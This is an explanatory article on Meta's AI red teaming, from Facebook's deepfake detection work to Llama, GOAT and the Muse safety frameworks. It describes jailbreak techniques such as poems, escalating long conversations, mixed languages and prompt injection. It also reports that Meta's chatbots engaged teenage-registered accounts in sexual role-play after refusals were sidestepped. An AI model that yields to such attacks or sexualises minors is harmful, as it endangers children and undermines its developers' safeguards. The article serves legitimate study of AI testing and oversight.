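# Meta's AI red team: adversarial testing of Llama and generative products

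## What is Meta's AI red team, and who has run it?

Meta's AI red team attacks the company's own AI systems to find their failures before other people do. It started in about 2019, when the company was still called Facebook, and its early targets were the programs that scan users' posts for nudity, hate speech and faked video. By 2023 its main target was Llama, a family of language models. In 2026 the work is done by a team in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's current AI division, which tests a newer family of models called Muse. Nearly all the detail about the group comes from Meta or from people who have worked there.

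Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system one is responsible for, to find its failures before others do. Tech Brew (2022) traced the term to military simulations at the US Department of Defense in the 1960s. Computer security later adopted it for staff who try to break into their own employer's systems. Cristian Canton Ferrer, the engineer who led Facebook's red team, traced the practice further back in *Abuses and misuses of AI*, a talk from about 2020. His example was the devil's advocate, the official whom the Catholic Church appointed to argue against making someone a saint. He assigned repairs to a separate "blue team".

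Safety tuning is a late stage of training that teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. A developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, then on a much smaller set of chosen examples so that it behaves like an assistant. For Llama 2, released in July 2023, Meta used 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first stage and began the second with about 27,000 examples, according to Canton's September 2023 lecture *Responsible AI in the age of GenAI*. Meta then trained two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, on people's preferences between answers, and used the scores to adjust Llama 2 further. Red teaming contributes to safety tuning by finding prompts that draw out harmful answers, which the developer can then train the model against.

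Meta released Llama with open weights, so anyone can download the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), run the model and alter it. This makes testing before release more important. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can correct a failure after users find it. Meta can publish a better version of an open model, but it can't change the copies people already have, and anyone with a copy can try to remove the safety tuning through further training.

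### Nudes, deepfakes and attackers who adapt

In 2019, users could get a nude photo past Facebook's moderation software by laying dots or a grid over the skin. When Facebook caught on, users switched to other shapes and patterns. *Facebook's plan to crack down on porn*, a short July 2020 write-up in The Hustle, described the AI Red Team as the company's attempt to get ahead of this by looking for patterns of failure, rather than for a bug as an ordinary security tester would. Another such pattern was that the hate-speech detector struggled with posts that mixed several languages.

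Tricks like these work because a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) learns whatever patterns separate its training examples, which may not be the ones a person would use. In the standard example, which Canton Ferrer's slides include, an image classifier labels a photo "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after someone adds a faint layer of calculated noise. The dots on Instagram exploited the same weakness without any mathematics.

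He called this kind of attack an abuse of AI: somebody forces a system into a mistake. A misuse is different, in that the system works perfectly well and somebody puts it to a bad purpose, such as generating faces of people who don't exist for the profiles of fake social media accounts. His team was to worry about both. Its method, as the slides lay it out, was to survey the company's risks, list the attacks that were feasible, imagine the worst cases, bring in experts on every part of the system concerned, and then persuade the people responsible for it that the threat deserved their attention. To rank the attacks he used a simple product:

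risk = severity × likelihood

Severity covers harm to people, lost money, leaked data, bad publicity, and the cost and time of a fix. Likelihood depends on how easy the attack is to discover, what it costs to carry out, and how motivated attackers are. The dots rate high on likelihood, regardless of their severity, because anyone with a photo editor could try them for free.

The larger project dealt with deepfakes, AI-made videos that show people doing or saying things they never did. Facebook's chief technology officer recalled a spring meeting with the AI Red Team about how adversaries were using published research to make deepfakes while few researchers were working on detection. The meeting led to the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest with $1 million in prizes. Canton Ferrer led the project at Facebook, according to the company's December 2019 launch announcement, *Deepfake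 Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site*.

Facebook hired more than 3,500 actors, filmed them and altered many of the videos with a range of deepfake methods. Contestants trained their detectors on more than 100,000 clips and could follow a public leaderboard, but the final ranking was based on 10,000 videos that no contestant had seen. Some of these were deepfakes from the internet. Others were harmless clips likely to confuse a detector, such as make-up tutorials. Facebook had also added distractions like face filters and changed frame rates. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reported 2,114 participants and 35,109 models.

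The best score on the public videos was 82.56% accuracy. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18% on the hidden videos after placing fourth on the public leaderboard, and the runner-up had placed 37th. No entrant reached 70% on the hidden set, so the public leader's accuracy fell by more than 12 points. The two sets aren't perfectly comparable, because Facebook made the hidden one harder by adding manipulations that the public one lacked. But greater difficulty alone would probably have lowered the scores and left the same detectors on top, so many contestants had evidently built detectors for the fakes they knew.

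Even the 65% accuracy slightly overstates how well the technology would work in practice because, as Canton Ferrer noted in the talk, deepfakes are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million uploaded videos are fake, and that a detector catches all 100 while wrongly flagging only 1% of the genuine ones. It will flag about 10,000 genuine videos along with the 100 fakes, so about 99% of its flags will be false. Accuracy measured on a test set with many fakes does not reflect this problem.

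Facebook then arranged attacks on the winning detectors. Academics from Oxford, the Technical University of Munich and the National University of Singapore presented ways to make them miss fakes and flag genuine videos. Canton Ferrer called an organised session of this sort a "risk-a-thon". His list of things to try on a deepfake detector included calculated noise, unfamiliar generation methods, scarves, hats and make-up. It also included people with burns or vitiligo, whom a detector might wrongly classify as fake.

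The team concluded from this that no fix lasts. His slides cite the Red Queen from *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must run as fast as she can to stay in place, and recommend defences that can learn to handle a new kind of attack from a few examples. Facebook described a similar approach in *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020). Whenever its detector, a set of eight neural networks, found a new deepfake, the company generated many similar ones and retrained the detector on them. Facebook wrote in that November post that the system was already in use, but did not say how many fakes it had caught. Seven months later, Kahn (2021) reported in *Facebook says it’s made a big leap forward in detecting deepfakes* that the company had not revealed whether it used automated detection at all. Either one of these accounts is wrong or Kahn missed the earlier post. In either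 case, outsiders could not check how well the defence worked.

### Cristian Canton Ferrer

Canton Ferrer, who often goes by Cristian Canton, was born in Terrassa, near Barcelona, in 1980 and earned a doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. He worked at Microsoft Research and at Vicon, a motion-capture company, before joining Facebook in 2016. He started there in the division that dealt with harmful content, misinformation and manipulated media, including material on terrorism and child safety. The AI Red Team grew out of that work. According to RSA Conference's *Cristian Canton*, a speaker biography, the team focused on weaknesses related to misinformation and election interference.

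Canton's new employer, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, dated the team to 2020 and called it the industry's first in a press release, *BSC appoints Cristian Canton as associate director* (2025). The date looks a year late, because Facebook announced the deepfake contest in September 2019 and the idea for it came out of a meeting with the team the previous spring. The claim to be first is also doubtful, or at least unproven. Tech Brew reported that Microsoft, Meta and Google had all set up versions of an AI red team since 2019, but did not say which came first.

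In 2021 he was promoted to lead Responsible AI, the part of the company that handled fairness, robustness, transparency and governance. Meta had two public embarrassments with language models in 2022. In August it opened the chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public, and the chatbot soon repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and false claims about the 2020 US election. In November Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it confidently presented invented science.

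Llama 2 followed in July 2023. In the lecture two months later, Canton Ferrer argued that developers can't rely on studying a language model's failures after people have begun to use it, because these models can do so many things and have learned from such varied data. He also said that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions scored in a fixed way, "do not tell the whole story". In his view, red teaming lets a developer explore the "long tails", meaning the rare and strange inputs that people type.

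If a failure occurs on one prompt in 100,000, a benchmark of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, while a service that answers a million prompts a day will encounter it about ten times a day. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random, and once one of them finds a prompt that works, others can copy it. The same problem had appeared in the deepfake contest, with a leaderboard in place of a benchmark. One weakness of the argument is that benchmark scores can be compared across models, whereas a red team that finds nothing may have tested a safe model or missed its failures. His slides touch on this with an item on judging red teaming by the improvements it brings to the model.

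In August 2023, Meta was among the companies that let visitors to Def Con, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, attack their chatbots. New England Public Media (2023) carried the account of a reporter who got one chatbot to write a news story about a "Great Depression of 1992" but failed to make any of them defame Taylor Swift. Canton Ferrer told the reporter that the data would help the companies understand how their models fail and which failures surprised them.

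He left Meta in 2025 for the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which announced his appointment as associate director that June. In an interview about the move, Ara's *Cristian Canton*, he praised European regulation and argued that taking longer to build AI properly could be better than winning a race. In September 2026 he told the Spanish newspaper elDiario that AI is not going to kill everyone and that the real risk is people with bad intentions misusing it (del Castillo, 2026, *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*).

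That is very close to the position in the 2020 slides, where the adversary is always a person, whether a user with a photo editor or somebody running fake accounts. His successors at Meta test for a wider range of risks. Their reports on the Muse models cover misuse in chemistry, biology and computer security, and also "loss of control", where the danger would come from the model's own behaviour.

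### From Responsible AI to Superintelligence Labs

In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. The Information learned of the decision from an internal post, and Reuters relayed its report that most of the staff would join the generative AI team, which Meta had formed that February to build products. According to Verdict, a Meta spokesperson confirmed the reorganisation to The Information and said the remaining staff would move to AI infrastructure. The spokesperson added that Meta would keep investing in safe AI and that the changes would help it to "better scale".

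Testers who work beside the people building a model can see it earlier and get problems fixed faster, but they lose some independence because they belong to the organisation that wants to ship the product. No public account shows which effect was stronger at Meta. It is also unclear how the breakup affected Canton Ferrer's own post, because the Barcelona Supercomputing Center described him as leading Responsible AI from 2021 onwards and did not mention an interruption.

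Joanna Bitton, an original member of Facebook's AI Red Team and one of the engineers who wrote up the deepfake results, later joined a group called GenAI Trust & Safety, according to InfoconDB's *Joanna Bitton*, a conference biography. She had also written AugLy, a software library that automates alterations like the dots and grids, changing text, images, audio and video in ways that can evade classifiers.

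Meta used another name, the Generative AI Red Team, in *AI Research Scientist, Generative AI Red Teaming*, an undated job advertisement from the Llama period. The team's purpose was to measure the safety of Meta's generative models, "in particular Llama models", and the new scientist would run red-teaming exercises before launches. Meta wanted applicants with a doctorate, at least a year of experience after it and a publication record, and preferred those who had worked on attacks against machine-learning systems. The salary was $117,000 to $173,000 a year before bonus and shares.

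In May 2025 Meta split its AI product organisation into smaller teams, without job cuts, as Axios reported in *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). About a month later Mark Zuckerberg put the company's AI work under the new Meta Superintelligence Labs and, as Fortune (2025) reported, made Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. Wang had run Scale AI, a company that labels training data.

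The new division has a "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment" team. Preparedness is the study of whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and alignment concerns whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The team and a separate AI Security Team signed three Meta reports in 2026: the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* in April, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* in June and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* in July. Summer Yue was the contact for the April report, Yue and Nathaniel Li for the June report, and Li alone for the July report. The reports don't identify the team's head, who may not be one of these contacts.

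Axios reported in *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (June 2026) that Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the AI security start-up Virtue AI, were joining Meta's Superintelligence Labs with some of their staff. Meta wanted them to strengthen security around AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

The size of Meta's AI red team is unknown, and Meta gave no headcount in its job advertisement or in the 2026 reports. The figure most often cited for Meta's testing is the roughly 350 people who attacked Llama 2 before its release, but most of them were not on the team. A few names from the team's early days are public. One is Stefan Hermanek, the product manager of Facebook's AI Red Team, who organised a meeting of AI red-teamers from companies and universities, according to RSA Conference's *Stefan Hermanek*.

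## How did Meta test Llama before release, and what did it find?

Before each Llama release, people tried to get harmful answers from the model, and Meta used what they found to train it further. More than 350 people took part for Llama 2 in 2023. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta also ran experiments on whether the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or plan a chemical or biological attack, and found that it gave no significant help. For Llama 4 in 2025, Meta used another AI model to do part of the adversarial testing and published far less about the results.

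These tests covered models that are no longer Meta's latest. Its current family began in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which the company announced in *Introducing Muse Spark*. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta's newer open-weights model is Muse Spark Open and that the company is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

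### Llama 2 and its 350 testers

Meta recruited the Llama 2 testers from its own staff, contract workers and outside vendors, according to *LLAMA 2*, the research paper that accompanied the model (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). The testers included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, civil rights, law and creative writing. Each tester received definitions of the risk categories and a few examples, then joined a subteam. Some subteams focused on a risk category, such as criminal planning, human trafficking or unqualified medical advice. Others focused on an attack vector, such as hypothetical questions, misspelled words or long conversations, which can be used to get past the safety tuning on any topic.

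After each conversation, the tester labelled the kind of risk and rated its degree on a five-point scale. Meta analysed the results of each exercise and used the conversations to train both Llama 2 and the models that scored its answers. Testers then attacked the next version, and the cycle continued for several months.

Early versions of the model produced harmful material without indicating that anything was wrong with it. Slightly later versions called the request inappropriate but fulfilled it anyway. A program that only searched for phrases of refusal would have marked those answers as safe, while a person reading the conversation would catch the failure more easily. Testers could also get around a refusal by asking for a song or a poem, or by surrounding the request with positive and empowering language.

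Meta ran separate tests of whether Llama 2 could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues reported only that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". They didn't describe the tests, and "marginal" could mean either that testers found few problems or that the problems were minor.

They were more precise about how quickly experts could break the model. Their measure, γ (gamma), counts the prompts that draw a violating response, meaning an output that breaks the developer's content rules:

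γ = prompts that draw a violating response ÷ person-hours of testing

Meta measured "robustness" by γ, the average number of successful prompts an expert found per hour, so a lower γ means a more robust model. Over several rounds of testing and retraining, γ for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. On average, an expert took about 33 minutes to find a successful prompt at the start and about 133 minutes at the end.

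That is a large improvement, but if successes come at random at a rate of 0.45 an hour, an expert still has about an 83% chance of at least one success against the later version in four hours.

γ also depends on the testers' skill and persistence, so it is hard to know how much of the fall came from the model. With the same model, better testers would get a higher γ, practice could also raise it, and running out of ideas would lower it. Touvron and colleagues didn't report how many experts took part in these rounds or whether the same people returned for each. A mildly bad answer also counts the same as a dangerous one, and they published γ only for the smallest Llama 2 model.

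Meta also kept the prompts that had worked and tried them again on each new candidate for release. On average, the new candidate rejected 90% of them. The other 10% still worked, even though Meta was training on data from the same exercises. The 90% figure probably overstates the progress, since a model can learn to refuse one prompt without learning to refuse the same request in different words. Touvron and colleagues didn't describe the prompts that still worked or report how many worked on the released model.

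To compare Llama 2 with other companies' models, Meta used about 2,000 adversarial prompts and had three people judge each answer, with the majority deciding. About 4% of answers from Llama 2's 34-billion-parameter version violated the content standards, the same rate as for Falcon, a rival open model. Falcon's answers were usually only a sentence or two long, which left less room for harm but also made them less helpful. Touvron and colleagues warned that the standards probably favoured Llama 2 and that they had tested only answers in English.

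Meta had these results for the 34-billion-parameter model but delayed its release because there had not been enough time to red-team it. This is the clearest evidence that red teaming affected what Meta released, not just how it trained the models.

### Llama 3 and the uplift tests

A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described a more specialised red team. Its members were experts in cybersecurity, attacks on machine-learning systems, responsible AI and "integrity", Meta's term for work against harmful content, along with people who knew the languages and content problems of particular countries. The paper did not report the team's size or a value for γ.

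The testers found that long conversations generally led to more harmful answers than single prompts. Someone could start with a fairly harmless request and ask for something more extreme each time, and once Llama 3 had produced harmful text it had trouble recovering. Mixing several languages in one conversation also weakened its defences, as did using languages with little training data, though answers in those languages were often too poor to be of much use to an attacker. Llama 3's ability to use tools such as web search created new openings for attack. When a tester asked for several tools at once, early versions sometimes ran all of them, including the one with the harmful request.

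Most of the published numbers came from automated tests. Meta's own benchmarks had more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. Because nobody outside the company could repeat these tests, Meta didn't name the competitors it compared itself with. It also used CyberSecEval, a suite of security tests it had made public. One of these covers prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads in order to take over its actions. These attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time against the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The same model complied with 10.4% of malicious requests to run code, compared with 3.8% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

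Meta tested whether Llama 3 could carry out a simulated ransomware attack on its own. The 70-billion-parameter model made 20 attempts and the 405-billion-parameter model made 23. Both found open ports on the target machine, but neither broke in.

A model that can't complete an attack by itself might still help a person do so. Meta examined this with uplift tests, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. The tests need this comparison because a model adds little danger if it only repeats what people could find with a web search.

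For the cyber test, 62 volunteers from inside Meta, half of them experts and half novices, tried to complete a hacking challenge using the internet. They then tried a different challenge of similar difficulty using both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Everyone worked without it first, so practice should, if anything, have made it look more useful than it was. But with 31 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the paper contains no completion rates that would help readers judge its size.

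In the chemical and biological test, teams of two spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams used only the internet. The remaining teams also had Llama 3, which Meta had connected to web search, software for running calculations and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists graded how each team proposed to acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver the agent, considering scientific accuracy, detail, the chance of avoiding detection and the probability of success.

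The teams with Llama 3 didn't produce significantly better plans, whether Meta analyzed the results together or separately by model and type of weapon. Meta concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

This was a much more serious test than anything Meta had described for Llama 2. Meta sensibly gave the model tools and papers, as a real attacker would, and ran a preliminary study to check that it would have enough participants. But it didn't publish the number of teams or their scores, so readers can't tell whether the difference was nearly zero or moderate but not statistically significant. Meta also didn't say whether the teams' copy of Llama 3 still had its safety tuning, which someone with the weights could try to remove. And the test covered only planning on paper, not the laboratory work, where an amateur might well fail.

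### How much Meta disclosed about Llama 4

Meta (2025) published a model card, a standard information sheet, with Llama 4 in April 2025. The card describes a red team much like the one for Llama 3. Meta consulted specialists on how a model might cause harm, turned their advice into goals for the testers and used the results to improve its benchmarks and training data. It singled out three critical risks: child safety, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

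Meta wrote that it had used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to test whether Llama 4 could help malicious people with weapons, but it didn't state the result. For cyberattacks, it concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable "catastrophic" outcomes. The wording resembles that of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, in which Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached a threshold for catastrophic risk if it couldn't reduce the danger. Ruling out catastrophic outcomes is a lower bar than the one in the Llama 3 study, which tested whether the model helped people at all, so a model that made ordinary hackers noticeably better could fail the Llama 3 test and still pass this one.

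| What Meta disclosed | Llama 2 (2023) | Llama 3 (2024) | Llama 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of red-teamers | More than 350 | Not given | Not given |
| Red team's rate of success | γ for one model, and the 90% figure | Not given | Not given |
| Chemical and biological tests | "Marginal" findings, no method | Detailed method, no significant uplift, no scores | Brief method, no result |
| Cyber tests | "Marginal" findings, no method | Uplift test with 62 people, plus benchmark scores | Brief method, a conclusion, no scores |

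Comparing Llama 4's model card with a research paper is a little unfair because a model card is much shorter, but one sentence would have been enough to give the result of the weapons tests. Meta explained its experiments best for Llama 3, but it published how often its human testers succeeded only for Llama 2.

### Automated attackers

People are especially good at attacks that develop over a conversation, but their time is expensive, which limits how many attacks a company can try, as Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues at the bank Capital One explained in *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025). Meta tried to get around this trade-off with GOAT, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, which uses one language model to attack another. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system. Its co-authors included Cristian Canton Ferrer and Joanna Bitton,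 both from Facebook's original red team.

GOAT works as follows:

1. The researchers give the attacker model a harmful goal and plain descriptions of seven jailbreak techniques, which are ways of making a model ignore its safety tuning. Examples include fictional scenarios and role play.
2. The attacker writes an opening message, and the target model replies.
3. The attacker writes an observation about the reply, a thought about its progress towards the goal, a strategy and a new message. The target receives only the message.
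4. The exchange continues for up to five turns. A separate judge model then checks the target's replies, and the attack counts as a success if any of them was unsafe.

The attacker model needs no special training in red teaming. Pavlova and colleagues used a model that Meta had trained to be helpful whether or not a request was safe, and they could add a new attack technique just by describing it. This makes it easy to take a technique that a human tester discovers and run it thousands of times.

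They tested GOAT on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with up to ten conversations for each request. The attack success rate was 97% against the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 88% against OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and 85% against the smallest Llama 2 model. Allowing ten conversations can raise the success rate a lot. An attack with a 30% chance of working in one conversation has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent ones (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Attackers can start as many new conversations as they like, so the ten-conversation rate is arguably more realistic than the rate for a single conversation.

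The newer Llama did worse than the older one, perhaps partly because Llama 2 could handle only short conversations. If a conversation reached that limit before Llama 2 produced anything unsafe, the researchers counted the attack as a failure.

Meta used GOAT in testing Llama 4. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of the model, described GOAT as simulating attackers of medium skill. GOAT covered known risks so that the human experts could spend their time looking for new ones. The announcement gave no success rate for GOAT against Llama 4.

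A figure appeared eleven months later in *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a successor to GOAT that writes its own opening prompts and combines text with images. GOAT, run for comparison, succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick, one of the two models released in April 2025, in 18.1% of conversations. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 97% because the new test allowed three turns instead of five, counted each conversation separately, gave GOAT broad content policies instead of specific goals and used a different judge.

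Comparisons within the new test are more useful. Both methods succeeded slightly more often against Meta's Maverick than against OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude Haiku. GOAT succeeded 15.2% of the time against GPT-4o and 13.8% against Haiku. FERRET succeeded 21.7% of the time against Maverick, 18.7% against GPT-4o and 15.3% against Haiku.

Rainbow Teaming, which Meta had used to help produce safety training data for Llama 3, searches for a variety of prompts instead of pursuing one goal through a conversation. It uses a grid with, for example, categories of risk along one side and styles of attack along the other, and looks for a working prompt for each square. At each step, a model rewrites a prompt from one square to suit another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that this is efficient because a prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes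 to work for another. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) lists as drawbacks that people must choose the categories in advance, that the method needs a lot of computing power and that it is unlikely to find a prompt for one specific behaviour. GOAT is better for a tester who already knows what to look for.

### Public tools and public testing

Meta shared some of its testing and defence tools with other developers through its Purple Llama project. The project's first CyberSecEval benchmark, released in December 2023 under a licence that lets anyone use it, covered seven models from Meta and OpenAI. On average, the models suggested insecure code 30% of the time and complied with 53% of requests to help with cyberattacks, according to *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023). Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) added prompt injection tests in *CyberSecEval 2*, and between 26% and 41% of the attacks succeeded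 against each model they tested. Outsiders can check these results because the tests are public, unlike Meta's internal benchmarks. Meta also released Llama Guard, a separate model that screens a chatbot's prompts and answers. With Llama 3, it cut violating responses in English by 86% but roughly doubled refusals of harmless requests. Developers choose whether to run Llama Guard, so someone who downloads Llama to do harm can leave it out.

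Meta also opened its models to testers it hadn't picked. In July 2023, Meta and six other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included internal and external testing before release. Hackers and members of the public tested its models at Def Con that August, but Meta had released Llama 2 a few weeks earlier, so their findings could improve only later models.

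## What did testing show about Meta's chatbots and Muse models?

Meta's internal tests found that its AI would produce inappropriate content even for users who said they were 13. The company still kept its main chatbot open to teenagers, and restricted it only after journalists presented similar findings in 2025. Meta has a rule that ties the release of its newer Muse models to test results, and under it the company judged that Muse Spark 1.1, released in July 2026, could be highly dangerous without safeguards but was acceptable with them. The rule covers catastrophes such as biological attacks, so it would not have kept the earlier chatbots away from teenagers.

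### Chatbots and teenage users

Meta AI is an assistant in Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Meta also lets users create chatbots with their own names and personalities. In January 2025 reporters began testing both while posing as users of different ages, and they described hundreds of these conversations in The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the user began by giving an age and school grade. It often refused at first or changed the subject, but the reporters regularly got past this by asking it to go back to the previous scene.

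In 2024, Llama 3's red team had reported a similar weakness in long conversations. Meta's staff also knew that the chatbots themselves had the problem. One employee's internal note described multiple red-teaming examples in which, "within a few prompts, the AI will violate its rules", even if the user claimed to be 13. Late in 2024, after a long campaign by safety staff, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to bar users registered as teenagers from user-created chatbots, but Meta AI remained available to everyone aged 13 and over.

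Meta called the Journal's testing manipulative, and a spokesman said the scenario was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Nusca (2025) pointed out in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* that the company didn't deny its products had behaved this way. Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*.

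That is one response in 5,000, so most teenagers probably saw little or no sexual content. But these were real responses to real teenagers, so "hypothetical" is the wrong word. If teenagers received ten million responses in those 30 days, about 2,000 were sexual. The average also includes conversations about homework and football, so it doesn't show how easily a 13-year-old who wants a sexual conversation can get one, which is closer to what the reporters tested.

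Meta nevertheless stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play and sharply limited explicit conversations in celebrities' voices. In further tests shortly before publication, The Wall Street Journal found that Meta AI still often went along with romantic scenarios when the user claimed to be underage. Because the new limits depended on the age in the account, a teenager who had given Instagram a false birth date could probably avoid them.

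Meta adopted the permissive rules after its chatbot did well in a red-teaming test at Def Con in August 2023. The chatbot was much less likely than its rivals to go off script, but it was also more boring. According to people who spoke to the Journal, product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for playing it too safe, and Meta loosened the limits. One change exempted romantic role-play from the ban on explicit content. If the Journal's sources are right, the good test result contributed to a decision to make the product less safe. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

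Four months after the Journal's investigation, Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined what chatbot behavior staff and contractors should accept when building and training the products. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, which summarized the Reuters story. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them.

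Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. The passages seem unlikely to have been a simple mistake, because the document recorded approval from the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist. Meta declined to provide the revised version.

The standards matter for red teaming because testers judge responses by the developer's rules. A tester who applied these standards would have rated a romantic message to a 14-year-old as acceptable. The chatbot could then send such messages, which most parents would object to, and still have a violation rate of zero.

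Meta also planned in 2025 to automate risk reviews of its products. An automated reviewer could work faster than a person, but if it only checked a chatbot against these standards, it would have approved the same message.

### The New Mexico case

More of Meta's internal records came out through a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed against the company in December 2023. The case was originally about social media feeds and protecting children from predators. In November 2025, Torrez won a dispute over including records about the chatbots, as Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported. Meta had argued that producing them was "entirely infeasible" with four months left before trial.

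The documents included warnings from early 2024, when the chatbots were released. That January, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to market a product that created under-18 romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this. In March, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

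Other messages in the filing support Meta's case. In February 2024 an employee reported Zuckerberg's view that at least younger teenagers should not have explicit conversations with the chatbots, and that adults should not have romantic ones with underage characters. Stone cited these instructions and accused the state of cherry-picking. The documents cited in the filing contained no messages written by Zuckerberg, so both sides relied on employees' accounts of what he wanted. A year after the employee's message, the Journal found both kinds of conversation on Meta's platforms.

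Meta's internal test results came up at the trial in February 2026. Damon McCoy, a New York University computer scientist and expert witness, cited tests in which the company's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. "Up to" suggests this was the worst of several results. Testers also tend to choose prompts likely to cause trouble, so an ordinary teenager would probably see a much lower rate.

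The university presented the result as a failure of Meta's chatbots in general, but Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) said in its headline that the product had not reached the public. The 67% failure rate is therefore poor evidence about the chatbots teenagers were using. The Journal's tests and the internal note are better evidence about those. Red teaming is meant to find high failure rates before release, and they are a reason to hold a product back.

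McCoy also told the court that internal documents showed Meta had released chatbot features without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*).

In January 2026, shortly before the trial and two years after Sinha's warning, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions entirely until it could build a new version. In March the jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and set a penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The verdict was about what Meta had told young people about the risks of its platforms, not about chatbots in particular.

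The judge's August ruling cited expert testimony on how adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions, and it ordered restrictions on the chatbots. The restrictions would apply only to children in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

### Ratings before and after safeguards

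In February 2025, while the Journal was still testing the chatbots, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026 Meta replaced it with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which added loss of control. The new framework applies whether Meta releases a model's weights, sells access to it or keeps it closed, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

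It works roughly like this:

1. Meta describes scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe.
2. It tests the model's abilities without safeguards. The model is "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to any of the scenarios.
3. If the risk is high, Meta adds safeguards and checks whether they work.
4. Meta releases the model only if the remaining risk is "moderate or lower".

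The first rating shows how much depends on the safeguards. A model that is harmless only because it refuses to help stops being harmless if its filters fail, unlike one that knows little about biology. The second rating also holds only while Meta controls how people use the model, which it can't do once it has released the weights.

Muse Spark 1.1 went through this process in July 2026. It replaced Muse Spark 1.0 as the model behind Meta AI, and Meta also began selling developers access to it through an API, a connection that lets their own software use the model. Developers could give it tools and build agents with it. Before safeguards, Meta rated it "high risk" for chemical and biological threats and could not rule out that rating for cybersecurity. After safeguards it rated both as "moderate or lower", which was also its rating for loss of control. (The wording isn't entirely consistent.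 On the opening page of its evaluation report, Meta wrote that it could not rule out high risk in either of the first two areas, which is weaker than the firm chemical and biological rating further on.)

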